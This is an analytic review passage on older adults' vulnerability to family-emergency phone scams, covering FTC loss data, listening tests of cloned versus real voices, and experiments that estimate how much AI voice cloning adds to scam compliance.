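The most relevant work in the collection is on what Japanese researchers call special fraud, in which a criminal pretends to be someone connected to the victim, such as a relative, friend or employee. Ueno and colleagues compared older victims with non-victims and found that the victims were more likely to be women, live alone, seldom go out, be overconfident about their ability to resist fraud, and respond quickly to phone calls and visitors.

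Several of these traits could be effects of the fraud rather than causes. For example, a woman who has lost her savings may go out less. Overconfidence is harder to explain that way. Gamble and colleagues also found that older American fraud victims tended to be overconfident about their financial knowledge. Responding quickly to the phone probably matters mainly at the first stage of the call, because it lets criminals reach more people.

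The evidence is more mixed on whether hasty people are also easier to persuade once they have answered. Nolte and colleagues, in the same collection, found that people who tend to act rashly when in a good mood were more willing to respond to Covid-19 scams. But the 2021 Japanese study found no significant link between scam vulnerability and tests of inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response.

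### Trust, loneliness and someone to ask

The studies give little support to the idea that lonely or trusting older adults are more likely to be victims. In Chicago, the sceptics and the compliers had nearly identical loneliness scores, and the compliers' slightly higher trust scores could easily be due to chance. In Ontario, victims and non-victims did not differ significantly in how far they trusted family, friends, neighbours or strangers. However, with only 51 victims and 100 non-victims, the Ontario comparison would miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time.

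General trust may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a grandmother who trusts nobody outside her family can still be very vulnerable to a caller who sounds like her grandson.

Other research connects isolation with fraud, but some findings point the opposite way. Ueno and colleagues cite one study in which victims of telemarketing fraud were more often divorced or separated, and another in which people who took part in more community activities were more likely to become victims, perhaps because they met more swindlers. Living alone was associated with special fraud in Japan, but in Ontario 49% of victims and 52% of non-victims lived alone. The size of a person's social network made no clear difference in Chicago.

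The risk from a family-emergency call probably depends on whether the target speaks to someone else before sending money. Network size and living arrangements are poor proxies for this. Donald had a family, but she obeyed the instruction to tell nobody. A person with one neighbour who drops in during the call may be better protected than a person who has ten friends but keeps the call secret. One of the nine Japanese statements came closer to measuring this, because it covered anxiety about discussing money with family and friends for fear of losing their trust. People who feel this anxiety may not consult the family and friends they have.

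### Are older people easier to defraud?

Researchers disagree about whether susceptibility rises with age, partly because they compare different groups. Studies that compare older people with one another have also produced different results. James and colleagues found in 2012 that susceptibility rose with age among older adults living in the community. Yu and colleagues found no link with age when their agent phoned people aged roughly 65 to 105. Those who were sceptical averaged 85.8 years, and those who complied averaged 86.2.

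Other studies comparing older and younger people offer little evidence that older people are more vulnerable to fraud. In the editorial's collection, Shang and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on internet fraud and found no consistent sign that older adults fell victim more often than other age groups. Nolte and colleagues found no difference between young, middle-aged and older adults in their willingness to respond to Covid-19 scams, and the older adults saw the offers as riskier and less beneficial. Yang and colleagues, however, point to research on cognitive decline and poor financial decisions in old age, and conclude that the literature has reached no clear consensus.

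Official complaints show a clearer pattern. The FTC's latest report to Congress, released on 19 October 2026, covers complaints from 2025. *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026) reports that people aged 60 and over were 14% less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report losing money, after adjusting for the size of each group. When they did lose money, they tended to lose more. Their median reported loss was about $900, and among people aged 80 and over it was $2,000, the highest of any age group. People aged 60 and over were also more than twice as likely as younger adults to report a loss above $100,000. Such losses made up 6% of their loss reports and 70% of the money they reported losing.

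The risk also depends heavily on the type of fraud. Older adults were 324% more likely than younger people to report losing money to a tech-support scam (about four times as likely) and 48% more likely to report a romance scam. However, they were less likely to report losses from online shopping fraud (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). A single measure of older people's susceptibility to fraud therefore averages over schemes that work in very different ways.

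Older adults lost a median of $3,000 to scams that began with a phone call, compared with $599 for scams that began on social media. The FTC report has no data on scams that use AI, as Novak points out, so it can't show whether cloned voices contributed to these losses.

Complaints are a poor measure of compliance. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, reports that people aged 60 and over filed 469,597 fraud reports, of which about 123,000, or 26%, involved a loss. That 26% is not a success rate for scams, because people who hang up on a caller posing as their grandson have little reason to file a report. Age is also optional on the form, and only 46% of fraud reports included it.

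The FTC's previous report, *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), suggests that older people may report frequent attempts and relatively few losses because they are better at avoiding losses or more willing to report a scam that failed. Older victims may also hide losses out of shame or, as Yu and colleagues suggest, for fear that others will question their competence and take away their independence.

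The size of the typical loss is uncertain for similar reasons. The 2025 report describes a study that matched the customer records of companies the FTC had sued against its complaints database. About 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with average losses under $1,000, compared with 6.7% in cases with larger losses. If victims of bigger frauds complain three times as often, the median reported loss is higher than the median real loss. Reports filed by other people, such as relatives, also affect the figures. In 2024 these made up about 16% of reports for people aged 80 and over, and their median loss was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the whole age group. Because so much fraud goes unreported, the FTC's estimate of what older adults actually lost in 2025 ranges from about $13 billion to $119.5 billion.

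Estimating how much cloned voices add to fraud against older adults requires the rate at which older people comply and the amount they lose. It doesn't require a comparison with younger people, because family-emergency callers target grandparents. The FTC figures are most useful for the amount lost. They suggest that a small number of very large losses could make up most of the total, so a cloned voice that helped criminals get second and third payments from the same victim might do more harm than one that only persuaded a few more people to comply.

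### What a familiar voice could amplify

None of the experiments and surveys above used a relative's voice, real or copied. They can show who is more likely to comply with an ordinary scam. We can only guess which of these risks a familiar voice makes worse, although some guesses are better founded than others.

A cloned voice seems most likely to raise compliance through emotion. There is some evidence that arousal makes people easier to defraud, and it is plausible that a daughter's cry is more upsetting than a stranger's. But criminals already get a strong reaction from a sobbing actor and a story about a pregnant woman. If the target panics early in the call anyway, a cloned voice may add little.

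Voice recognition is different because impostors without a clone can't rely on it and have to make excuses for how they sound. A good clone would remove the need for excuses if older listeners accept it as the real person, which listening tests would have to measure. Cloning might also change the effect of overconfidence. Someone who is sure they would know their grandson's voice anywhere would hang up on a bad imitation but might trust a good one completely.

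A familiar voice could also make targets act more hastily by shortening the time they spend wondering who is calling. Less doubt about the caller might weaken the protection of having someone to consult, because a grandmother who believes she has just spoken to her grandson has no reason to ring him and check.

The effect of financial literacy probably depends little on the voice, since knowing about interest rates doesn't help anyone judge whether a relative is in jail. General trust and loneliness had no clear effect. A person's savings and habit of ignoring unknown numbers should stay the same whoever is calling. The effect of dementia is harder to guess. People with dementia who answered the Chicago agent complied so often that a better voice had little room to raise the rate, but an impostor call that depends on recognising someone may work quite differently on a person whose memory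 for voices is failing.

Scam awareness could raise or lower the risk from cloned voices. People who have heard of voice cloning may distrust even a perfect copy, but people who know only to be wary of a caller who sounds strange may find a good copy reassuring. Many earlier warnings told people to listen for a strange-sounding voice.

The answer also depends on the measure researchers use. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of listeners who know little about scams and 30% of those who know a lot comply with an ordinary call. If a clone triples everyone's odds of complying, the rates rise to 82% and 56%. Compliance nearly doubles among the well informed and rises by about a third among the poorly informed, even though the clone changed the odds equally for both. The increase in percentage points is also larger for the well informed, at 26 points against 22.

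On those assumptions, a clone would add more new victims among well-informed listeners than among an equal number of poorly informed ones. Victims of cloned calls would then know more about scams, on average, than victims of ordinary calls. Researchers could test this by measuring scam awareness before the calls and confirming which voice each person heard.

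## Can older listeners tell a cloned voice from a real one

Many listening tests ask whether a person or a computer produced a voice, which researchers call a question of naturalness. Others ask whether two recordings come from the same person, which is a question of identity. People answer the two questions differently. A grandmother who hears "Grandma?" on the phone faces the question of identity, because she tries to work out which grandchild is calling and is unlikely to wonder whether the caller is human.

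A cloned voice can fail by sounding artificial or by not sounding like the person it copies. An impostor who blames a cold always sounds human, but he may not sound like the grandson. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, point out that listeners may be unable to tell a clone from a real recording and still not hear it as the person it copies. Identity probably matters more at the belief stage of the call, since most people assume a sobbing caller is a person. Naturalness starts to matter when the listener has heard of voice cloning and is suspicious.

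### Sensitivity and bias

A score on a real-or-AI test depends on both how well someone hears the difference and how readily they answer "AI". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the two.

Suppose two women each hear 100 real voices and 100 clones. Ann calls 80 of the real voices and 50 of the clones human. Beth is warier and calls 50 of the real voices and 20 of the clones human. Both give 130 right answers out of 200, or 65%. But Beth catches 80 clones to Ann's 50, and she also mistakes half of the real voices for clones.

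The measure of sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Ann's d′ is 0.84 − 0 and Beth's is 0 − (−0.84), so both score 0.84 and hear the difference equally well. Someone who is guessing scores 0. The measure of bias, c, is minus the average of the two z values. It is −0.42 for Ann, who leans towards "human", and +0.42 for Beth, who leans towards "AI".

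A public warning about voice cloning could make an older listener more likely to judge any voice fake without making her better at telling cloned voices from real ones. She would then hang up on more criminals, but also on more real relatives.

### Does it sound human?

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, to clone the voices of 40 English speakers from about four minutes of speech each. In October 2024, 50 British listeners aged 18 to 65 heard each real voice and each clone say one sentence, and judged whether it was human or AI. They called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human.

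The formula gives z values of 0.31 and 0.20 for those percentages and a d′ of 0.10. That matches the reported average, which was not significantly different from zero. The listeners were right 52% of the time and tended to answer "human". In a second experiment, 50 other people judged 72% of the real voices and 70% of the clones to be human.

This was a hard test, because the researchers had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, left such sounds in. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings each, and played 300 listeners clips averaging about five seconds. The listeners called 67.4% of the real voices real and 60.8% of the clones AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.7, a little below Ann's and Beth's. About a fifth of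 the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

Listeners were more accurate with longer clips and with spontaneous speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% when the speaker was reading aloud and 76.7% when the speaker was talking freely. A scam call in which a "grandson" sobs two sentences and hands over the phone gives the listener very little speech to judge.

Most other tests fall in a similar range. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 of them and found that accuracy was between 60% and 80% in many and far lower in a few.

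Accuracy in the laboratory also depends on which other voices people hear. Lavan's group played the same 40 real voices to another set of listeners, mixed with cruder synthetic voices that didn't copy a real person. These listeners called 81% of the real voices human, compared with 62% when the other voices were clones. When people suspect that half the voices are fake but can't tell which, they start doubting the real ones.

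Very few calls that seem to come from relatives are fake. Suppose that one in every 1,000 such calls uses a clone, and a grandmother judges them as well as Barrington's average listener. In 1,000 calls, she would suspect about 326 genuine ones and have a 61% chance of suspecting the cloned one, so only about one suspicion in 540 would be correct. Nobody could keep suspecting their family that often, so in everyday life people presumably assume that callers are human and would catch fewer clones than the tests suggest.

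Voice cloning has also advanced since 2024. *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer* compares people with their clones from three systems, including a newer ElevenLabs model. On average, listeners rated the clones as more humanlike, warmer, more authoritative and more trustworthy than the people they copied, so the "not yet" in the title of Lavan's paper may already be out of date.

### Scam scripts read by a computer

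Most of these tests use neutral sentences. Lavan's speakers, for example, read a passage about rainbows. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) instead used the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. Each lasted 10 to 15 seconds and had a calm and an urgent version. Two synthetic voices from the service Play.ht and two American men read the same words, including the "ums" written into the scripts, for a total of eight AI clips and eight human clips.

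The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They reported listening for pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the synthetic voices reproduced. They were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

The researchers report a d′ near zero and conclude that the listeners couldn't tell the voices apart, but this seems inconsistent with the listeners' accuracy. If people are right 37.5% of the time on equal numbers of real and AI clips, d′ should be about −0.6 or lower, meaning that they heard a difference but labelled it the wrong way round. One possible reason is that two men reading "um" off a script sounded less natural than the software. The experiment used only four voices, so the result may reflect those voices more than scam calls in general.

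The synthetic voices were also stock voices that did not imitate any real person, so the experiment is more relevant to automated bank-impostor calls than to calls that clone a grandson's voice.

### Does it sound like the same person?

In a separate test, Barrington's group played pairs of clips to 304 other listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83.3% of the time. For pairs with two different people, the researchers made the test harder by matching each speaker with the most similar-sounding other speaker in the collection.

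Tang and Groh's test is much larger, with 1,290 listeners and 100 American public figures. They made the clones with Cartesia Sonic 3, another commercial system. Listeners heard a recording of a speaker, then a second clip that was real or cloned, and said whether the speaker was the same. When the clips came from different people, the two speakers matched in sex, broad age group and regional or ethnic accent.

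| What listeners compared | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83.3% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11.1% | 26% |

The rates of "same" answers differ widely between the two tests, but in both, the clone's rate was much closer to the real person's than to a stranger's, about 81% of the way from the stranger's rate to the real person's in Barrington's test and 77% in Tang and Groh's. Part of the difference between the tests probably comes from the recordings. Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips through the same web page, presumably often in one room with one microphone. Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews and podcasts, and when both clips came from a single recording,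 "same" answers rose to 91%.

Listeners accepted the clone 7.5 times as often as a different person in one test and 2.3 times as often in the other. These ratios are the closest figures in the listening tests to the effect of a clone at the belief stage, but neither belongs in the loss formula as it stands. The listeners had heard the real voice seconds earlier, whereas a grandmother has to rely on memory. The strangers in the tests also couldn't say they had a cold, or cry, so a stranger on the phone probably passes more easily than they did, which would make the ratio smaller.

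Some clones were also much better than others. In Tang and Groh's test, most listeners heard the clone as a different person for 26% of the 400 clone pairs, and they split evenly on another 16%. A criminal impersonating a grandson they have never spoken to has no good way to know whether the clone is a bad one.

### What changes with age

Few of the listeners tested so far were older adults. Barrington's group found no significant effect of age in either test, but their listeners averaged 35, with a standard deviation of 12 years, so very few can have been over 60. Over two-thirds of Tang and Groh's listeners who gave their age were between 18 and 34.

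Björn Herrmann, a hearing researcher in Toronto, reported in 2023 that the older listeners he tested found AI speech more natural than younger adults did, noticed it less often when nobody had warned them, and were worse at telling it from human speech. Herrmann and Cui (2025) investigated why in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*.

Hearing loss was one possible reason older listeners did worse. People commonly lose the ability to hear high-pitched sound as they age, particularly above 4 kHz, and synthetic speech seems to be less detailed at those pitches. If younger people were relying on that difference, removing all sound above 4 kHz should bring them down to the older group's level. The researchers tested this with 58 people aged 22 to 38 and 60 aged 54 to 79. Removing the high-pitched sound made no significant difference to sensitivity, and the younger group still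 did better.

Their next experiment tested prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. An actress said "Say the word" followed by a neutral word, in tones that ranged from angry to pleasantly surprised. The 161 participants named the emotion, and older listeners were less accurate. In both age groups, people who were better at naming emotions were also better at spotting AI speech, even after the researchers accounted for hearing and experience with voice assistants.

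Younger listeners outscored older ones by a full standard deviation in d′. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen younger listener would outperform a randomly chosen older one about 76% of the time. The older group recognised human speech nearly as well as the younger group, and their errors came mostly from accepting synthetic voices as human. Speech melody explained only part of the gap, and age had a separate effect.

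The finding about hearing is limited because Herrmann and Cui excluded people who used hearing aids, and the remaining older participants had fairly mild hearing loss on average. An 85-year-old with poor hearing might well do worse because of it.

The synthetic speech was also old. It came from Google's WaveNet voices, which use a technology Google first described in 2016, and it didn't imitate a specific person. An age gap can appear only if the speech has flaws that younger people can hear. Lavan's listeners, whose average age was in the thirties, scored a d′ of 0.10 on modern clones, which leaves older people almost no room to do worse. Older adults' disadvantage in telling whether a voice is human may therefore shrink as clones improve, because people of all ages will fail.

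Older people also seem to be worse at judging whether two real voices belong to the same person. In *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* (2025), 42 people aged 19 to 35 and 32 people aged 65 to 83 judged whether two clips came from the same speaker. The older group had lower sensitivity, and both groups were more inclined to answer "same" when the speakers were young. If this carries over to the phone, it would help anyone who impersonates a grandchild, with or without a clone.

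In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gradually altered people's own voices and asked when they stopped recognising themselves. The older participants still recognised themselves after more alteration. But the study had only 21 participants, none over 64, and recognising one's own voice is an unusual case because people normally hear it from inside their own heads.

Older listeners who are worse at matching voices are more easily fooled by strangers as well as by clones. If an 80-year-old woman would accept many young men's voices as her grandson's, cloning his voice raises a caller's chance of fooling her by less than it would with a listener who rejects every other voice. To measure how much cloning adds, tests need to report how often older people accept a stranger's voice as well as how often they accept a clone.

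### Voices people know well

Nearly all these listeners were judging the voices of strangers or public figures, while the victim of a family-emergency scam has known the voice for years. She would presumably be harder to fool, and some evidence supports this.

Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adults who knew each other. 47 of these adults rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance, and 47 people who knew none of the speakers rated the same clips. The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. The people who knew the voices rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence.

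The researchers suggest that cloning software pulls accents and speaking styles towards a common norm that listeners like. This would also explain why clones seem warmer and more humanlike than the original voices. Strangers hear a pleasant voice, while friends notice that it has changed. These ratings measure impressions, though, and a friend who finds a clone slightly less trustworthy may still believe it is real.

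Relatives may be better than strangers at spotting a clone, because the brain appears to represent the voices of people we know personally in finer detail (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025, *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*). Lavan's group also thinks that a clone which fools strangers may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Hope McVean, a doctoral student in forensic linguistics, reported preliminary results from 120 listeners in an article for CREST, a British centre for security research. The listeners correctly identified about 73% of AI samples of Linus Sebastian, an internet personality with a limited following, but only 63% of samples of Donald Trump. Some relied on their opinion of the speaker, including one who decided that a clip must be genuine because the man in it was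 an "idiot". In another study, which Gohsen and colleagues describe, listeners recognised the cloned voice of a university professor they knew in 37% of cases.

Neither result shows how well listeners would detect a clone of a grandson's voice. Far more recordings exist of Trump than of Sebastian, so Trump's clones may have been better. People also know a president or a professor mainly from public speaking and have seldom heard either cry or mumble. The "idiot" comment suggests that listeners judge what a voice says along with how it sounds. If the same is true within families, a caller who uses the right pet name may get away with a worse clone.

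Knowing a speaker's voice could even make a relative easier to fool. A person's voice sounds different depending on mood, illness and the quality of the line, and strangers often mistake two recordings of one speaker for two people. Tang and Groh cite research showing that people make this mistake less with voices they know. The skill that lets a grandmother recognise her grandson when he has a cold may also lead her to overlook small errors in a clone of his voice. That depends on whether the errors resemble the ways his voice normally varies.

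It is also unclear how much of what listeners feel about a person carries over to a clone of that person's voice. In two studies reported in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), virtual characters spoke in the cloned voices of people the listeners already knew, and little of what the listeners felt about those people transferred to the characters. But the listeners were judging artificial characters, so the finding may not apply to a fraud call in which a mother believes she is talking to her daughter.

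### A bad line and a frightened listener

People took almost all of these tests calmly, with clean sound, and often through headphones. An ordinary phone call removes much of the high-pitched part of speech. Herrmann and Cui roughly imitated this by filtering out sound above 4 kHz. The filter neither helped nor harmed people's ability to spot AI speech, but it made them slightly more likely to call the synthetic voices artificial. Phone networks also compress sound and drop parts of it, which the filter doesn't reproduce.

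The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026) describes research in which listeners in noisy conditions understood cloned voices better than the human voices they were copied from. Researchers don't yet know why. An older person who struggles to follow phone calls could find a clone of a grandson's voice easier to understand than his real voice.

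The worse the phone line, the less a criminal probably gains from cloning a relative's or friend's voice instead of using a stranger's. A bad line hides the clone's flaws, but it also makes it harder for the listener to notice that a stranger's voice is the wrong one. Sobbing has the same effect.

Fear might also make people worse at recognizing cloned voices, but the available studies only partly test this. Gohsen's group asked 30 people to tell real newsreaders from clones while doing a simple memory task. This light mental effort did not generally reduce their accuracy, and accuracy improved when they watched related news footage instead. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, gave 47 listeners several cues that might have altered their trust, including emotional ones. None had a significant overall effect on how well they detected synthetic speech.

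A memory exercise does not cause the panic of hearing that your daughter has hit a pregnant woman with her car, and ethics boards, with good reason, would not readily allow a test that did. Real panic probably leaves people less attention for the voice, which would also help impostors who don't use a clone.

### Believing the voice and paying the caller

Even with a perfect test of detection, we would know little about how many people hand over money. Noticing that something is wrong doesn't always stop people, as in Susan Donald's $9,000 case. Bhatti's group cites an experiment by Tu and colleagues in which people often went along with scam calls despite having voiced suspicion.

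People who are completely fooled by a cloned voice may still not pay. In the invented figures used earlier, half of the people who believed the ordinary call never agreed to pay. Listening tests don't measure whether people who believe a call go on to agree to pay.

Lancaster University describes McVean's thesis as a study of whether frauds with copied voices are more likely to fail because of how the voice sounds or because of what the caller says. If the caller's story is usually the reason, a better voice would not make many of those calls succeed.

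## Experiments that put AI voices into scam calls

A direct test of cloning would make the same scam call to two groups of older adults, using a relative's cloned voice for one group and a stranger's voice for the other, and count how many in each group paid. Each published experiment does part of this. The largest presented family emergencies to thousands of participants, but none of them heard a relative's voice or could lose money.

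### A survey of 4,100 American adults

Heiding and colleagues recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each participant listened to one recorded phone call or read a transcript of one, then rated the caller's persuasiveness, trustworthiness, human-likeness and sentiment on five-point scales. Participants who got a scam call also said whether they would do what the caller asked.

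Some conditions used harmless conversations as a baseline for how each voice came across. The others used five scam scenarios: a call about a MasterCard account, a Gmail support call, a donation request, a call involving the police and a grandmother, and a call from a sister in distress. The voices came from human speakers and six AI systems: Meta's Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's voice mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. Four of the eight authors work at Meta, but listeners rated Meta's voice less humanlike than Sesame's, so the affiliation doesn't seem to have biased the results in Meta's favor.

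In the harmless conversations, listeners rated Sesame's voice and a cloned ElevenLabs voice about as humanlike as a real person's. In the scam calls, ratings fell on all four scales, for both recordings and transcripts. Transcripts have no voice, so people were reacting mainly to the story.

Overall, 16.5% of the people who got an AI scam call answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would comply. The sister call, in a cloned ElevenLabs voice, had the highest rate, at 36.1%. Among the calls in human voices, the rate was 32.6% for the donation request and 24.1% for the police-and-grandmother call.

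The researchers also report that the odds of complying were 5.33 times as high for the sister call as for the MasterCard call. The two calls told different stories, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cloning. The odds ratio also overstates the difference in compliance rates. The two figures together imply that roughly 10% of people complied with the MasterCard call, which makes the compliance rate for the sister call about 3.8 times as high.

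### Why 36.1% against 24.1% doesn't measure cloning

The survey's closest comparison between a cloned voice and another voice in a family emergency is the sister call against the police-and-grandmother call. Compliance was 36.1% for the sister call and 24.1% for the police-and-grandmother call, a ratio of about 1.5. The 37 conditions averaged 111 people each. If these two groups were about that size, chance alone would make any true ratio from 1.0 to 2.3 plausible.

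The sister and grandmother calls differed in their stories as well as their voices. In the same survey, the MasterCard and donation calls used the same five AI voices, yet the odds of complying were about three times as high for the donation call. That gap is larger than the one between the sister and grandmother calls, where the odds ratio is about 1.8, so the stories could account for the whole difference between those two calls.

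Measuring how much the clone added would require a human actor to read the sister's story too. The researchers' main comparison of AI and human voices covers the MasterCard, Gmail and donation calls, in which the caller is a stranger. Their headline results for the sister call give a rate only for the clone. That 36% compliance rate would be double an actor's if the actor had reached 18%, but no improvement if the actor had also reached 36%.

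The odds ratios imply that about 24% of people complied with the donation call across the voices tested, compared with 32.6% for the version read by a human actor. This comparison is rough, because the researchers may have adjusted the odds ratios for other factors, and they report that some AI voices matched or slightly surpassed human ones in ratings. But it doesn't suggest that AI voices are generally more persuasive than a person reading the same words.

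The cloned voice in this survey also came from someone the participants didn't know, whereas a grandmother would think of a cloned voice as a copy of a relative's. Everyone assigned to the sister call heard the same recording, so it could not have copied each participant's own sister, and some participants presumably have no sister. In effect, they heard a convincing stranger tell a story about a sister. The software had copied a real person's voice, but participants had no memory of that voice to compare the copy with.

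On that reading, 36.1% is closer to a baseline for an emotional call in an unfamiliar voice than to a measure of how well a familiar voice works. A real sister's voice might have done better, but imagining that a caller is a sister may also be easier than recognising her. A participant who simply accepts that the caller is a sister doesn't have to decide whether to believe it, which is the stage where a poor clone would fail.

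### "Unsure", stated intentions and age

The 36.1% combines people who said "yes" with people who said "unsure". On a real call, an unsure person might hang up and phone her daughter, or the "attorney" might persuade her. Counting unsure people makes sense for measuring how many people are at risk, but it can distort the ratio between the rates for two calls.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 12% of the people who heard the clone said yes and 24% were unsure, while for the other call 12% said yes and 12% were unsure. Adding the yes and unsure answers gives 36% and 24%, a ratio of 1.5, even though the same share of people said yes to both calls. If the split were instead 18% yes and 18% unsure for the clone, and 6% yes and 18% unsure for the other call, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the share saying yes would be three times as high for the clone.

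People also may not do what they say they would. Survey participants may say yes because they don't have to find the money, or no because they aren't afraid that a relative will spend the night in jail. Susan Donald would presumably have said no if asked in advance whether she would hand a stranger $9,000 in cash. The survey also leaves out people who never pick up the phone and those whose bank or family stops the payment, so the share of real calls that end in a loss must be far below 36%.

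A ratio between two calls could still be accurate despite these problems if people misjudged themselves equally in both. That seems unlikely when one call is more frightening, because a calm person probably underestimates the effect of fear.

The main results also combine adults of all ages. If a quarter of the participants were 60 or over, a group of 111 would include about 28 of them. A compliance rate of 36% among 28 people is consistent with a true rate of about 21% to 54%. The survey was designed to compare voices and stories across all adults, and it would have needed several times as many older participants to make the same comparisons among them alone.

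### What persuaded people

Persuasiveness predicted compliance best of the four ratings, whether or not the participant thought the caller was human. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the caller's words and delivery matter more than a perfect imitation of a human voice.

This fits the history of the family-emergency scam, but the persuasiveness rating is weak evidence. Each participant both rated the caller and said whether they would comply, and anyone inclined to comply is likely to call the caller persuasive. The four ratings also rose and fell together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The researchers could randomize which voice people heard but not how persuasive they found it. The human-likeness scale measured naturalness, as most of the listening tests do. None of the four scales measured whether the voice sounded like someone the listener knew, which is the quality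 a clone adds.

Participants mostly answered "AI", whether the caller was AI or human. They correctly identified AI callers 70.3% of the time, but human callers only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. These figures give a sensitivity, d′, between about −0.2 and 0.4, so participants could barely hear a difference. People who used AI often did no better than people who never used it.

These wary listeners may have been harder to persuade than an older person who answers the phone while busy with something else. Some of the 12 people Heiding and colleagues interviewed said an AI voice made them more suspicious than the same words did as text. In the Chicago experiment, a live agent was much more effective than an email with the same story. An artificial voice with audible flaws may therefore lose some of the advantage that speech has over writing, and a bad clone could be less effective than no clone.

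### Calls to people who didn't know about the experiment

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) observed how people responded to scam calls, rather than asking what they would do, by phoning them without telling them about the study. In March 2017 an automatic dialler called the work numbers of 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University, 300 for each of ten versions of a scam. Anyone who picked up heard a recorded announcement from either the US tax agency or an invented university payroll office. The recording asked them to press 1 to continue and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded only that they had pressed a key, not which one.

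Most calls reached voicemail. Of the people called, 256 (8.5%) pressed 1 and 148 (4.9%) entered something when asked for the digits. The researchers then revealed the experiment and asked whether the call had been convincing. They subtracted 37 people who had entered digits but said they were not convinced, some of whom had typed false numbers. That left 111 people (3.7%), whom the researchers called "possibly tricked".

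The ten versions allow several comparisons. The ranges in this table are 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Change to the call | Possibly tricked before | Possibly tricked after | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice → recorded human voice | 2 of 300 | 6 of 300 | 3.0 | 0.6 to 15 |
| Number only → number with a trusted name | 21 of 300 | 31 of 300 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.5 |
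| Washington number → toll-free number | 2 of 300 | 12 of 300 | 6.0 | 1.4 to 27 |
| Tax agency → employer, both from local numbers | 6 of 300 | 21 of 300 | 3.5 | 1.4 to 8.5 |

The human voice tricked 6 people and the synthetic voice 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap shrinks to 8 against 6 when everyone who entered digits is counted. The synthetic voice came from 2017 text-to-speech software and read out an announcement, so it is a poor stand-in for a modern clone. The result is more useful as a warning that, even with 300 people in each group, a trial of a rare outcome can leave the ratio between the two success rates almost completely unknown.

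According to the abstract, a spoofed caller ID had a significant effect, but the experiment tested caller ID in two ways. When the phone displayed the name of the payroll office along with the number, the count of people tricked rose from 21 to 31. This increase was larger than the difference the human voice made, but Tu and colleagues did not consider it significant after correcting for their seven comparisons. Calling from a toll-free number instead of a Washington one did have a significant effect, though they described it as small.

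The clearest result concerned whom the caller claimed to be. The two payroll announcements that displayed no name tricked 39 of 600 people, while two tax announcements tricked 3 of 600, a ratio of 13. But the payroll calls showed a local area code and those tax calls showed a Washington one, so the number may explain part of the gap. The last row of the table uses a tax call that also came from a local number, and the employer's name still produced a ratio of 3.5. Three people who were tricked said they had trusted the caller ID because they thought the number belonged to the university, but it only had the same area code.

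A scam caller posing as a relative in an emergency claims a closer relationship than one posing as an employer, with or without a cloned voice. If that claim accounts for much of the scam's success, calls without cloning already benefit from it, and cloning adds only the rest.

On the first day of the week-long experiment, the university's journalism school emailed a warning to its staff. The telephone office also blocked some of the calls for several hours, and complaints led the ethics board to pause the project for about 12 hours. The dialler mixed the ten versions in random order, so these interruptions should have affected all ten about equally, though they may have lowered the overall rate. The participants were also at work, on office phones, and risked four digits instead of their savings, so the 3.7% can't serve as a baseline for calls to grandparents.

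### Clones of people the participants knew

*You Creep! It Really Worked!*, presented at the New Security Paradigms Workshop in August 2025, describes one of the few experiments to use the voices of people the listeners knew. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair provided a voice to clone, and the other received a scam call in the cloned voice from a number they trusted.

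The researchers analysed participants' accounts of the experience for recurring themes. They report that a familiar voice from a trusted number was highly persuasive and led people to comply with the request. Both the people who lent their voices and those who took the calls thought the trick would work especially well in a family emergency.

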